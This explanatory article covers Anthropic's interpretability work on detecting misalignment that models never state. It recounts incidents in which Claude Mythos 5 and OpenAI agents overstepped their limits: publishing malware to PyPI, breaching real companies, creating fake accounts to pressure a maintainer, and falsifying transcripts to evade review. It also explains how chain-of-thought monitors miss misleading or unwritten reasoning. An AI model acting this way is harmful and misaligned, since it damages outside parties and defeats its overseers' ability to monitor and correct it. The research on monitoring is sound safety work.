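On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety soon, including monitoring models for misalignment that they don't express in words. The team's priorities had already shifted substantially over the previous year.

### From decomposing networks to present safety work

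Lindsey describes the old agenda as a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team would decompose a network into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce behaviour. This work led from toy models to sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Research that takes 18 months would affect safety in June 2028, after Amodei's 2027 deadline even if that means the end of 2027.

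The team is also starting research that describes model cognition at "different levels of abstraction". The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) it published in May give some idea of what this could mean, because researchers can use their descriptions without a complete list of features.

Lindsey names three directions: monitoring "unverbalized misalignment", finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic science of model cognition and generalisation. Decomposition was "historically" the primary focus and no longer is, but the team was still working on it in June 2026, when it presented a new variety of sparse autoencoder.

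Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave the team's disappointment with reverse engineering as one reason. Lindsey's case for Anthropic's change starts with what safety work now needs. Anthropic wants interpretability to help explain misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

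### Why written reasoning may become a poorer guide

Developers catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and chain of thought. Lindsey is concerned that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking internally. Suppose a model is attacking a website and works out that the site belongs to a real company. A monitor can flag this if the model has to write it down to use it, but otherwise the transcript may contain only a series of commands.

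Lindsey cites two recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey does not quantify these changes, but refers readers to the two companies' safety documents for the measurements.

The Mythos 5.2 finding concerns the model's ability to reason silently. A model with that ability may still write out most of its reasoning, especially on a task with too many steps to complete internally. But developers who rely on the chain of thought need the model to write down the incriminating steps, and a model that gets better at silent reasoning is less likely to need to write them down.

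Reasoning that a model does write down can also mislead people. Anthropic made this mistake itself in the summer of 2026.

### How Anthropic misjudged what Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

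In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company. It read that one of the company's users would periodically install a certain Python package, whose name nobody had yet registered. So Mythos 5 published malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a real company's database.

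Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic reported that the model seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them.

The best evidence for the reversal came from a test that didn't require looking inside the model. Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its reasoning during the incident. The model could evidently recognise these signs, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

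The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same share as without the added signs. When the researchers added a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

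Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5's own recent activity outweighed its instructions. It stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read before acting was a user message reminding it which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A model like this may do harm in this way without any hidden plan.

### What the activations added

These experiments show that what Mythos 5 wrote about the simulation had little effect on what it did. They don't show whether it had doubts it never wrote down, which the interpretability tools were meant to find out.

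Anthropic used NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens, or T-lens. To make a T-lens for the word "probably", researchers average the activations that come just before that word in a large body of text. They can then measure how closely any other activation resembles this average. A close match suggests that the model is representing something like "probably", even if it writes something else.

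| What Anthropic examined | Result | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens scores for words of doubt, in sentences that called the environment simulated | Elevated at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in a matched control | The difference is small, and single words are hard to interpret |
| NLA explanations for 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation | 44 (19%) indicated that something was real | The NLA may have invented this |
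| NLA explanations for 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless | 103 (4%) consistently described rationalisation | The model was in fact writing an argument for carrying on |

Anthropic considered the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts. That seems right, and the 19% is hard to interpret. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real one. A good imitation would probably produce much the same activation as a real page, so "real" could be one of the plausible details that NLAs tend to add. It would help to know how often the NLA's descriptions include "real" when the same model is using simulated pages.

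The case is stronger because the T-lens and the NLA work differently and are unlikely to produce the same errors. Their results also fit Mythos 5's answers when Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether it might be causing real harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

The tools gave a different result for an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens to work out whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. The NLAs showed consistent rationalisation at one point in the run, just after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, Anthropic found no evidence in the activations behind the model's reasoning that it was hiding uncertainty or secretly believed the environment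 was real. This makes it somewhat more likely that the model was biased but sincere, though the tools could have missed something.

Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both are reliable only if the model can identify why it acted and reports it honestly. Internal evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account, so it could be especially useful for biased reasoning, where the model may be unable to detect its bias. In this investigation, however, the internal evidence mostly supported conclusions that the behavioural experiments had already made likely.

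### A second investigation, without activations

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned a lot about a similar incident from the model's behaviour and written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

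During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment.

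With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Their results also show that a monitor may have little to read. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the models did discuss the question, they often justified themselves badly. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers' projects also contain one.

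Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust the results. If a model correctly says its environment is simulated and then attacks, researchers can't easily tell whether it would do the same in real use. This problem could get worse for behavioural methods in general.

### Whether monitors need a model's internals

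Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought after the fact to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the model's actions as harmless. This supports Lindsey's argument, although this case involved misleading reasoning, while the evidence from Mythos 5.2 concerns reasoning that a model leaves out.

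But other safeguards would have worked. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, for cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Developers don't need to know what a model believes to stop it from uploading malware. The case for internal monitoring is stronger when an action looks ordinary and only the reason for it is alarming.

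In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI said its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The failure was therefore not evidence that such monitoring doesn't work.

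Later investigators had a harder job, partly because the main model was no longer available to question. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of those it evaluated had been successfully falsified in places. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51, and argued that the model looked unreadable because nobody had examined its internals, but accepted that this was partly because the tools are new. An interpretability investigation also needs the model itself or activations saved at the time, so developers would have to plan for it before anything goes wrong.

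Linear probes may be a more practical way to monitor a model's internals while it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at a task) and describes probes that detect it in real time. However, it is much easier to label training examples of a model cheating on a test than examples of a thought it never wrote down.

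False alarms would also be a serious problem. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000 would produce about 481,000 false alarms in that collection. NLA explanations are far too error-prone to use alone at this scale, but they could help people or other models investigate the few transcripts that still look suspicious after checks that use less compute.

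### Causes and generalisation

The root cause of misbehaviour can be easy to find if the training data contains an obvious fault, such as the mistranslated examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in Russian. Anthropic found no cause as clear in the case of Mythos 5. Its researchers saw biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more tasks designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it.

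Newer models behave better, but it isn't clear how much better. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. To find out whether they would hold back on the real internet, researchers would want to know whether that stated belief determined their behaviour.

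The team's planned work on generalisation is relevant to a question that AISI left open. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that Mythos 5's alignment training might carry over well to direct questions about right and wrong but less well to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this without detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's team has that information and access to the model's activations. It could compare what the model represents when answering a question about an attack with what it represents when carrying one out.

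Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, so it was relying on the model's good behaviour elsewhere to carry over.
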